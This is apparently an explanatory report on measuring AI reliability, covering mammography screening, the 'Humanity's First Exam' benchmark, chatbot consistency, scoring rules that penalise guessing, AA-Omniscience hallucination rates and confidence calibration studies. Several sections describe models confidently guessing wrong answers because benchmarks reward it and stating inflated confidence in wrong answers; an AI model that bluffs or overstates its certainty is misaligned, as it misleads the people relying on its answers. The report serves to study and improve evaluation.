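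*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI program working alone with the radiologists who read the scans first, using 249,402 Danish screenings. When the program's threshold was set to give about as many false alarms as the radiologists, it detected 1,273 of 2,033 cancers and they detected 1,291. The program caught more interval cancers than the radiologists (117 versus 39) but missed more of the cancers that screening had found.

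Part of that contrast follows from the definitions. A cancer counts as an interval cancer only if the radiologists' final verdict missed it, so the first readers could hardly do well on that group, and almost any additional reader would find some they had overlooked. Still, the program and the radiologists clearly tended to miss different cancers, so the two together can do better than either alone.

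An AI system's score on its own can be a very poor guide to how well people do when they use it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

A system can match the human error rate and still make errors that nobody would expect from a person, such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests for such errors with 544 prompts that most adults should find easy. In one, the system sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, the clause order or the look of the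 picture but require the same skill.

The researchers gave each model every prompt six times, then calculated how it would do on four answers drawn at random from those six. In the formulas below, c is the number of correct answers out of six, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. In the example, a model answers three of the four prompts in a family correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times. The first three rows apply to the fourth prompt.

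| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | chance that a single answer is right | c / 6 | 83.3% |
| pass@4 | chance that at least one of four answers is right | 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4) | 100% |
| pass^4 | chance that all four answers are right | C(c, 4) / C(6, 4) | 33.3% |
| family pass@4 | chance that at least one of 16 answers is right, four for each prompt | 1 − the product of (1 − pass@4) over the four prompts | 100% |
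| family pass^4 | chance that all 16 answers are right | the product of pass^4 over the four prompts | 33.3% |
| Family Reliability Gap | how far reliability falls short of ability | family pass@4 − family pass^4 | 66.7 points |

The model in the example made one mistake in 24 answers, an accuracy of 96%, but it has only a one-in-three chance of getting all 16 right. Kelly and colleagues average the first three metrics over all 544 prompts and the others over all 136 families.

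The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, and each had a family pass@4 of 100%. Their average family pass^4 was 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small differences in accuracy become large ones on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on family pass^4.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families. It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts, which it got wrong nearly every time. Asking such a model the same question again will seldom expose a mistake. Asking a slightly different question might, because among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one prompt. Asking another company's model is of limited help, because it may make the same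 mistake. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. This figure is approximate because another AI model labelled the errors, and it also reflects the mix of prompts, 58% of which include an image. But images do seem to be a weakness. The nine best models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text and 64% to 89% on prompts with images. Longer reasoning helped little with images. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its family pass^4 rose only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks.

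### What the exam can and cannot say about people

None of these figures estimates how often models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they used seven models to filter the variants in a similar way. TruthfulQA had also searched for questions that a model would get wrong. Nearly all the models in the final results came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting prompts, so the filter didn't target those models directly, though they may well share weaknesses with their predecessors.

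A second filter favoured people because the researchers kept an original prompt only if at least three of four people solved it, with pen and paper but no calculator or internet. Individuals answered correctly 80.3% of the time on the 315 candidate prompts and 90.8% of the time on the 136 that passed both this filter and a later quality check.

Even so, 12 of the 18 models scored above 90.8% on single attempts. On a test made of questions that a model had gotten wrong and that most people could solve, most of the models therefore made fewer mistakes per answer than a person did. The people answered only the original questions, but models found originals and variants about equally hard, so this probably makes little difference.

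The exam has no human score comparable to family pass^4, because each person tried each question once and never saw the variants. If a person who is right 90.8% of the time made errors at random, they would get 16 answers right in a row only about 21% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because people's mistakes also cluster on particular questions and anyone who answered the same question four times would remember their earlier answers. But the Family Reliability Gap compares models with perfection, so it does not measure the difference between models and people.

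The kinds of questions that people and models get wrong are better evidence of a difference between them. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following prompts (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and most accurate on vision (84%). Models were most accurate on mathematical and rule-following prompts (98%) and least accurate on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models.

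The selection of prompts may exaggerate that reversal. Models are very good at logic, so a logic question that a model gets wrong is likely to be unusually fiddly, and people with only pen and paper will find it hard too. But a model can get a picture wrong that people find easy. The reversal might be weaker among ordinary questions that weren't chosen because models struggle with them.

People also made some errors usually associated with chatbots. When a prompt asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Three of the four also added or left out a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence.

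The most useful result for someone checking a model's work may be that human agreement didn't predict model accuracy. Models averaged 89% on questions that all four people solved and 93% on those that only three solved. Users who focus on the questions people find difficult will check the wrong answers at least some of the time.

### Answers that change from day to day

People usually ask a chatbot a question once, on the day they need the answer. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a British fact-checking charity that put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff analysed the answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency, which means giving materially the same answer over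 time and when the question is worded differently.

Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But the fact-checkers found clearly inconsistent answers in a handful of cases, including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer. These cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that one correct answer does not guarantee that the next will be correct. Other weaknesses could persist however often someone asked. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout the country.

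Full Fact scored the chatbots against its own benchmark answers. Hanson and Sandberg's question applies here too, because an official on a helpline might also give different answers on different days, and people reading an outdated leaflet would get the same wrong answer every day.

### How many answers it takes to prove a low error rate

A system can answer n questions without a mistake by luck. If its true error rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers conventionally rule out any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 flawless answers, testers can put the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. To put it below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 flawless answers.

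A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it will answer 3,000 questions without a mistake only 22% of the time. Testers who want to allow for one mistake and still show a rate below 0.1% need about 4,700 questions.

Comparing a system with people takes more work, because both error rates are uncertain. The usual formula for the number of questions on each side is

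n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that is. Telling an error rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 questions per side. At the one minute per question that was typical in *Humanity's First Exam*, a person would need 38 hours to answer them all, and questions for specialists would take far longer.

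The number of test questions needed grows quickly as both sides make fewer errors. The pharmacist with the reference book made 5 errors per 1,000 answers. To show that a system with 3 errors per 1,000 is better, testers would need about 15,600 questions per side. If only one error in ten is dangerous, comparing just the dangerous errors would take about 157,000 questions per side.

Testing an AI system and people on the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed to show that the system makes fewer errors, but only if both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the system misses 1% of questions and people miss 2%, including every question the system misses. Then about 800 shared questions are enough, because every disagreement favours the system. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the number goes back up to about 2,300. Showing that a system makes fewer errors than people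 therefore gets harder as its errors differ more in kind from theirs.

All of this assumes independent questions of the kind that users ask. Three thousand answers to one question would show only whether the system can answer that question. GPT-6.2 Astra gave 3,264 answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. If those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.5 points. Kelly and colleagues report 1.5 points, about what 370 independent answers would give, because they allow for the similarity of answers within a family.

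Even the Swedish mammography trial was too small to compare the rarest errors reliably. It recorded 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a 12% reduction that could easily be chance. Gommers and colleagues set out to show only that AI support did not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, and they succeeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 12% reduction, they would have needed about 590,000 women in each group, roughly eleven times as many as they had.

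## Scoring tests so that guessing does not pay

Most tests of AI systems give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argues that this is a large part of why models still confidently state falsehoods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) revises the argument and adds experiments.

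### Why training leaves errors behind

The argument starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Even if every sentence in the training text is true, the model can only guess a person's birthday if the text never gives it. The model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns that recur throughout the text, but no pattern connects a person with a birthday.

To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half random falsehoods of the same form. Then use the model to sort the pile, by calling a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. A model that sorts badly will also write falsehoods, because

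error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − (valid replies / wrong replies) − δ

For unknown birthdays, the sorting is no better than tossing a coin. The first term is then about 2 × ½ = 1, so the model will be wrong nearly every time. The second term is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model gives to everything above the cutoff and the share of real text that falls there. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because while this gap exists, a simple rescaling would improve the model's predictions.

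According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next item will be one a sample doesn't contain is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. So if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of similar questions will be about people whose birthday the text never gives. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of those questions wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, which are used here only to estimate how many are missing. The exact bound subtracts a margin for chance and for lucky guesses. With 100 million training statements and δ at zero, it is about 18%.

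This explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since it appears many times in the training text. It doesn't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented books and articles in reference lists, although authors publicise their work and most titles appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Models have miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because they receive the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells words out before it answers, counts the Ds reliably.

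None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished model. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable. One of their proofs uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs. If the model may also abstain, the proof shows only that it must leave some questions unanswered to avoid error. The two papers are therefore compatible on this point, and the practical question is how much a model has to leave unanswered to be reliable.

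### Why "I don't know" never wins

Developers use post-training to make models admit ignorance, but the benchmarks reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Developers who pick the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

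Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors would get a 5 or 6.

Results from two OpenAI models show how much scoring by accuracy alone can distort a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would count, so they should guess. GPT-5-mini moved ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2%, but its errors rose to 76.7%. Guessing added 5.8 correct answers and 55.9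 wrong ones per 100 questions, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been right to decline.

Kalai and colleagues argue that making models more accurate won't eliminate the problem. Accuracy will never reach 100%, they say, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because a model still scores better by guessing when a search turns up nothing useful.

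### A penalty that sets a threshold

The remedy is to deduct points for mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

points from answering. This is more than zero when p(1 + L) > L, which means when p > L / (1 + L). Call that confidence threshold t. Solving for L gives

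L = t / (1 − t)

A tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than 75% likely to be right should deduct 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points for each wrong answer. The first version of the paper gives the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%, but the Nature version has 3. A 50% threshold needs a penalty of 1, and a 90% threshold needs 9. Testers can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 75% credit for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer.

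Exam boards have used such penalties for years, for example in Indian entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose that testers also state the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions, and that they do this in the benchmarks developers already compete on. A separate hallucination test would help less, because a developer who improved on it could lose points on all the others.

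Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because a model without that information has to use a single level of caution, which will suit some penalties better than others. With that information, a model can guess in a pub quiz and decline to answer when unsure of a drug dose, so one model could be best whatever the penalty.

The scheme is crude in other ways, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It has no category for an answer that is right but vague, such as "some time in autumn", and it treats a near miss the same as a complete fabrication. It also doesn't fit a biography with forty claims well. A finer method has the model attach a probability to each answer and scores the probability itself.

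### What models do when they know the penalty

The Nature article includes a test of the proposal on four models from late 2025, again with SimpleQA. The researchers added a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The percentages below were calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within about one percentage point.

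| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Most users would accept that trade, but a developer who reports only accuracy would see a drop from 49% to 42% and might leave the safeguard out.

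Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule with each question, which helped even without the safeguard. With a 1-point penalty for mistakes, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the safeguard raised every model's score further at every penalty. When the penalty was zero, abstaining had no benefit, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead, and the safeguard no longer reduced accuracy.

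But stating the rule was far from enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, the instructions were to answer only if more than 75% or 90% likely to be right, respectively. Without the safeguard, all four models still had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. A threshold works only if the model can tell how likely it is to be right, and these models were badly overconfident.

A model could learn to be careful only when someone states a penalty for wrong answers, and keep guessing in ordinary conversation, where people rarely mention a confidence threshold. Tests with stated penalties show whether a model can adjust its caution. Testers also need questions without stated penalties to find out how cautious it is by default, as Kalai and colleagues accept. Companies can partly address the problem by putting a threshold in the instructions their chatbot receives before each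 conversation.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) of Artificial Analysis cite Kalai and colleagues' argument as a reason for building the *AA-Omniscience* test. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. They are told to answer only if confident, because it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

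Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coke, a fuel made from coal, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

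index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. According to Jackson and colleagues, the instructions ask models to be confident before answering but don't give a number, so each model has to decide how much confidence is enough.

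The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. People easily misread it as the share of answers that are false. Multiplying the rate by the percentage of questions that the model did not get right gives the number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

Of the 36 models in the 2025 results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, at 39%, but they had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but guessed less, which gave it the highest index, 4.8. Only three models scored above zero. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth, with a hallucination rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues point out that no real model did this, and even the most reticent one attempted 42% of the questions. Still, the index would rank a model that never answers above 33 real ones,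 which shows how poor those models were at recognising what they didn't know and how little the index measures usefulness.

The questions and the grading are weaker points. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and people checked its work. Because the firm used the results of leading models to make sure the set was hard enough, the scores, like those on TruthfulQA, are a poor guide to how models handle everyday questions. The grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more than the three alternatives did. However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders sometimes accept long wrong answers. Questions with a short, exact answer should reduce that risk.

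Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, because they can account for a growing share of a model's apparent mistakes. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised ambiguous and erroneous questions in October for version 1.1. The firm also removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, and added new ones. *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 questions for the new version.

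Models scored on average 2 points lower on version 1.1 than on the original. Some models' scores may have shifted by much more than the average, so scores from version 1.1 should not be compared with those published in 2025.

### The results in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the highest index, now called the net score, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. The model scores 67, with an accuracy of 79%. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model answered about 12 in every 100 questions wrongly. Since it failed to answer 21 in every 100 correctly, its hallucination rate is about 12 out of 21, or 57%, give or take 6 points for rounding. The tested version includes a "fallback" option. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June, this option could pass questions that raised safety concerns to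 another Claude model, so another model may have contributed to Fable 5.2's score.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This means it gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. Since GPT-6.2 Astra got fewer than 79% of the questions right, it must have given at least 12 wrong answers per 100 questions.

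Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort share the lowest rate, 4%. This figure applies only to the effort settings tested.

A low rate means little without the accuracy, because a model can get one by declining to answer almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On an older list from Artificial Analysis, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%.

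The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 questions right, gets 2.2 wrong on average and declines the other 52.8. Its rate is 2.2 out of the 55 it didn't get right, or 4%. If it then learns the answers to 50 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 95 right and still gets 2.2 wrong, but its rate is now 2.2 out of 5, or 44%. This arithmetic may explain part of the high rate of a very accurate model.

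In real models, too, one kind of failure can fall while another rises. In September, on the original test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Per 100 questions, the newer model gave 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the two had the same index score. A user who minds a wrong answer more than she values a correct one would have been better off with Claude Fable 5.

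### The penalty decides which model wins

An invented example shows how much the choice of penalty matters. Model A has an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 59%. It gives 40 × 0.59 = 23.6 wrong answers per 100 questions. Model B has an accuracy of 45% and a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gives 55 × 0.04 = 2.2 wrong answers. Neither gives partial answers, so A declines 16.4 questions and B declines 52.8.

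| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 45 |
| 1 | 50% | 36.4 | 42.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −10.8 | 38.4 |
| 9 | 90% | −152.4 | 25.2 |

Model A scores higher than B until the penalty for a mistake exceeds about 0.7 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 41%. At a penalty of 9, A scores far below a model that never answers. The two models are the same in every row, so which one counts as more truthful depends on the standard the tester chose.

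The table could still be unfair to A, because A gave all its answers under the same instructions. If the instructions had stated a 9-point penalty for each mistake, A might have given only its 50 most confident answers. If 49 of those were right, it would score 40 and beat B. A can answer more questions correctly than B, but we can't tell from these scores whether it could also be more careful when asked. To find out, testers would have to rerun the test with each penalty stated, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

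### What an unanswered question costs, and who should set the threshold

Most of these schemes score an abstention as zero, which ignores what the person who asked does next. In practice they will try another source, such as memory or a book, and may still end up with a wrong answer.

Suppose people believe whatever a model tells them and rely on their own memory when it declines to answer. If their memory is wrong on 40% of the declined questions, Model A's users end up with 23.6 + 6.6 = 30.2 false beliefs per 100 questions, and Model B's users with 2.2 + 21.1 = 23.3. The first number in each sum comes from the model's errors and the second from the users' own. But the questions a model declines are often hard. If people get more than 59% of them wrong, B's users end up with more false beliefs than A's, despite B's much lower error rate. If people look up the declined questions in a good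 reference book instead, B's users end up with far fewer false beliefs than A's.

If all errors do equal harm, one way to choose t is to set it to the accuracy of whatever the person would otherwise rely on, so that the system answers only when it is more likely to be right. In the earlier example about doses, members of the public got 60% right from memory, which gives a penalty of 1.5, and the pharmacist with the book got 99.5%, which gives a penalty of 199. The threshold should be somewhat lower if looking things up is slow or expensive, and higher if a wrong answer would do harm that a person without an answer would avoid, for example by waiting to take a pill until she can ask someone.

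The best threshold therefore varies from person to person and question to question, and nobody is well placed to set it for everyone. Users know most about their own alternatives, but they seldom say how sure they want an answer to be, so developers have to choose a default. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, which is compatible with any penalty for wrong answers greater than zero.

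Testers also choose how much wrong answers count, sometimes without naming a threshold. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5% in its overall ranking of models. On those two components together, Model A would earn 8.05 points and Model B 9.3. Kalai and colleagues think a test's thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary or even random, as long as the instructions state them. Such thresholds are enough for comparing models, but a hospital has to commit to a single threshold.

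Regulators could set minimum thresholds for fields where mistakes are dangerous. Elsewhere, it makes more sense to let users choose the threshold, with a cautious default. Users can ask for a best guess if they want one, but if they get a confident guess without asking, they may never find out that it was a guess.

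## Matching stated confidence to actual accuracy

A system that is unsure of an answer can give it and state how likely it is to be right, instead of simply guessing or abstaining. The person who asked can then decide whether to rely on it. This helps only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### How to score a stated probability

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

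ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and the score can be calculated without sorting answers into groups. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

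Nobody can expect to improve their Brier score by misreporting what they believe. Suppose a student thinks her answer has a 70% chance of being right. If she says 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she claims to be certain, she expects 0.30, and if she says 50%, she expects 0.25. For any belief p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change the first term by stating a different number, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so her expected penalty is lowest when she states p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Without the squaring, the penalty would be the absolute difference between q and y. She would then expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%, so she would score better by exaggerating her confidence.

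### Three systems that are right equally often

Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. A user has time to check 20 answers and starts with the ones the system is least sure of.

| System | Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | Errors left after 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.16 | about 16 |
| B | 95% on 80 questions, 20% on 20 | 76 and 4 | 0 | 0.07 | 4 |
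| C | 98% on all 100 | 80 | 0.18 | 0.192 | about 16 |

Systems A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's stated confidence shows the user which answers to check. With A or C, she has to pick 20 at random and finds 4 of the 20 errors on average, while with B she finds 16.

Researchers call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones *discrimination*. They usually measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A and C score 0.5, no better than chance, and B scores 0.875.

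C's fault is easier to repair than A's. Anyone with a record of C's answers can learn to read "98%" as "80%", which turns C into A. No such adjustment turns A into B, because A's numbers contain no information about which answers are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy, which gets a perfect ECE. The Brier score distinguishes A from B, but it also depends on how many answers are right, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration either.

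### Fifteen models and one volunteer

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that the questions could not get into training data. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter were calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option. The third type asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and the fourth for facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models chose one of four options and stated a probability from 0 to 100. Each model took the test three times.

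Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini was right more often (83% of the time, against 76% for Claude), but its expected calibration error was slightly worse. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models in the test, had the worst Brier score, 0.367.

Five models scored worse than calibrated guessing, even though all five got more than half the questions right. Calibrated guessing means picking an option at random and always stating 25% confidence, which scores 0.1875 (lower is better). This is an odd baseline, because a perfectly calibrated system that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% also does worse, scoring 0.24.

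A fairer test compares each model's score with the score it would have received by stating its own overall accuracy every time (lower is better). Varying their confidence improved the scores of Claude Opus 4.1 (0.191 against 0.220) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.227 against 0.239) but did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made Claude Sonnet 4's score slightly worse and Flash-Lite's far worse (0.367 against 0.247).

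The human baseline, a single volunteer, scored 0.105, almost level with the two best models. The models' lead of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same model. The volunteer answered all 200 questions in one session, with internet access and exactly one minute for each. The volunteer also had the lowest ECE, 0.053, against 0.067 for the best model, but 200 questions are too few to show that this difference is meaningful. If a perfectly calibrated person gives 20 answers at 70% confidence, the share that are correct will typically differ from 70% by about 8 points through chance alone. The volunteer's published results are also slightly inconsistent, since overall accuracy is 70.5% but accuracy on the four question types, with 50 questions each, averages 66%.

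The comparison is therefore decent evidence that the best of these models could match one hurried person with a browser. It doesn't show how they compare with an expert who has time to think, and all 15 models predate the leading ones of late 2026.

### Too little change with difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, with an analysis plan publicly registered beforehand. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from a law school admission test, but most were underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

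To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models then stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from American life tables. On average, the models stated a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was under 10%, and an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, when the true chance was 92%.

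Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s. Michael and colleagues say this happens because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. The five models sold as reasoning models did much better on this task, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the other six.

A figure such as "9 points overconfident" depends on both the model and the test, and a harder test would have given a larger gap. A system that is usually more accurate than its users may well be underconfident on the ordinary questions they ask, which leads them to check answers needlessly, and overconfident on the few hard ones, where they most need a warning.

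### The "Clean Scores" audit

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Luis M. Sánchez (2026) tested confidence on tasks closer to office work. The audit used a folder of invented finance and insurance documents and 41 questions, each designed to need two to five linked look-ups. One leading model from each of six companies searched the folder with ordinary software tools. The models answered every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder ("clean") and three times with the full folder ("buried"). With each answer, they stated their confidence from 0 to 100 and listed the files they relied on.

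OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers in the clean condition with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. In the buried condition, its answers with at least 90% confidence averaged 98.4% confidence and 81.4% accuracy. These figures are close to System C's. A user who checked only answers below 90% confidence would have checked nothing in the clean condition and missed all 21 errors.

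Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 behaved more like System B. In the clean condition, it gave 97 answers with a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. Of its other 26 answers, 69% were right. Sánchez chose these two models as examples because their confidence was the least and the most spread out, not because they were the worst and the best. In the buried condition, Google's and Meta's models were about 19 points overconfident in their top-band answers, compared with 17 for OpenAI's.

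Sánchez also found problems with the scoring. The marking program looked for the expected text, so it could reject "$8.4M" when the answer key had "$8.4 million". Accepting such equivalents would turn 46 wrong marks into right ones across all the models and both conditions. Sánchez then reviewed a sample of 84 answers without seeing which model had written them, which led to two of the 41 questions being excluded as defective. For a third question, the key required information that the question had not asked for, and only three companies' models had included it.

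These faults change the results considerably. Under the original marks, the models had stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers in the buried condition. Under a provisional regrading, that share fell to about 50%. Many confident errors remained under every scoring method Sánchez tried, but the gap between 98% confidence and 82% accuracy comes from the original marks and may be too large. The 123 answers also cover only 41 questions, so they are weaker evidence than answers to 123 separate questions would be. Sánchez declined to rank the models.

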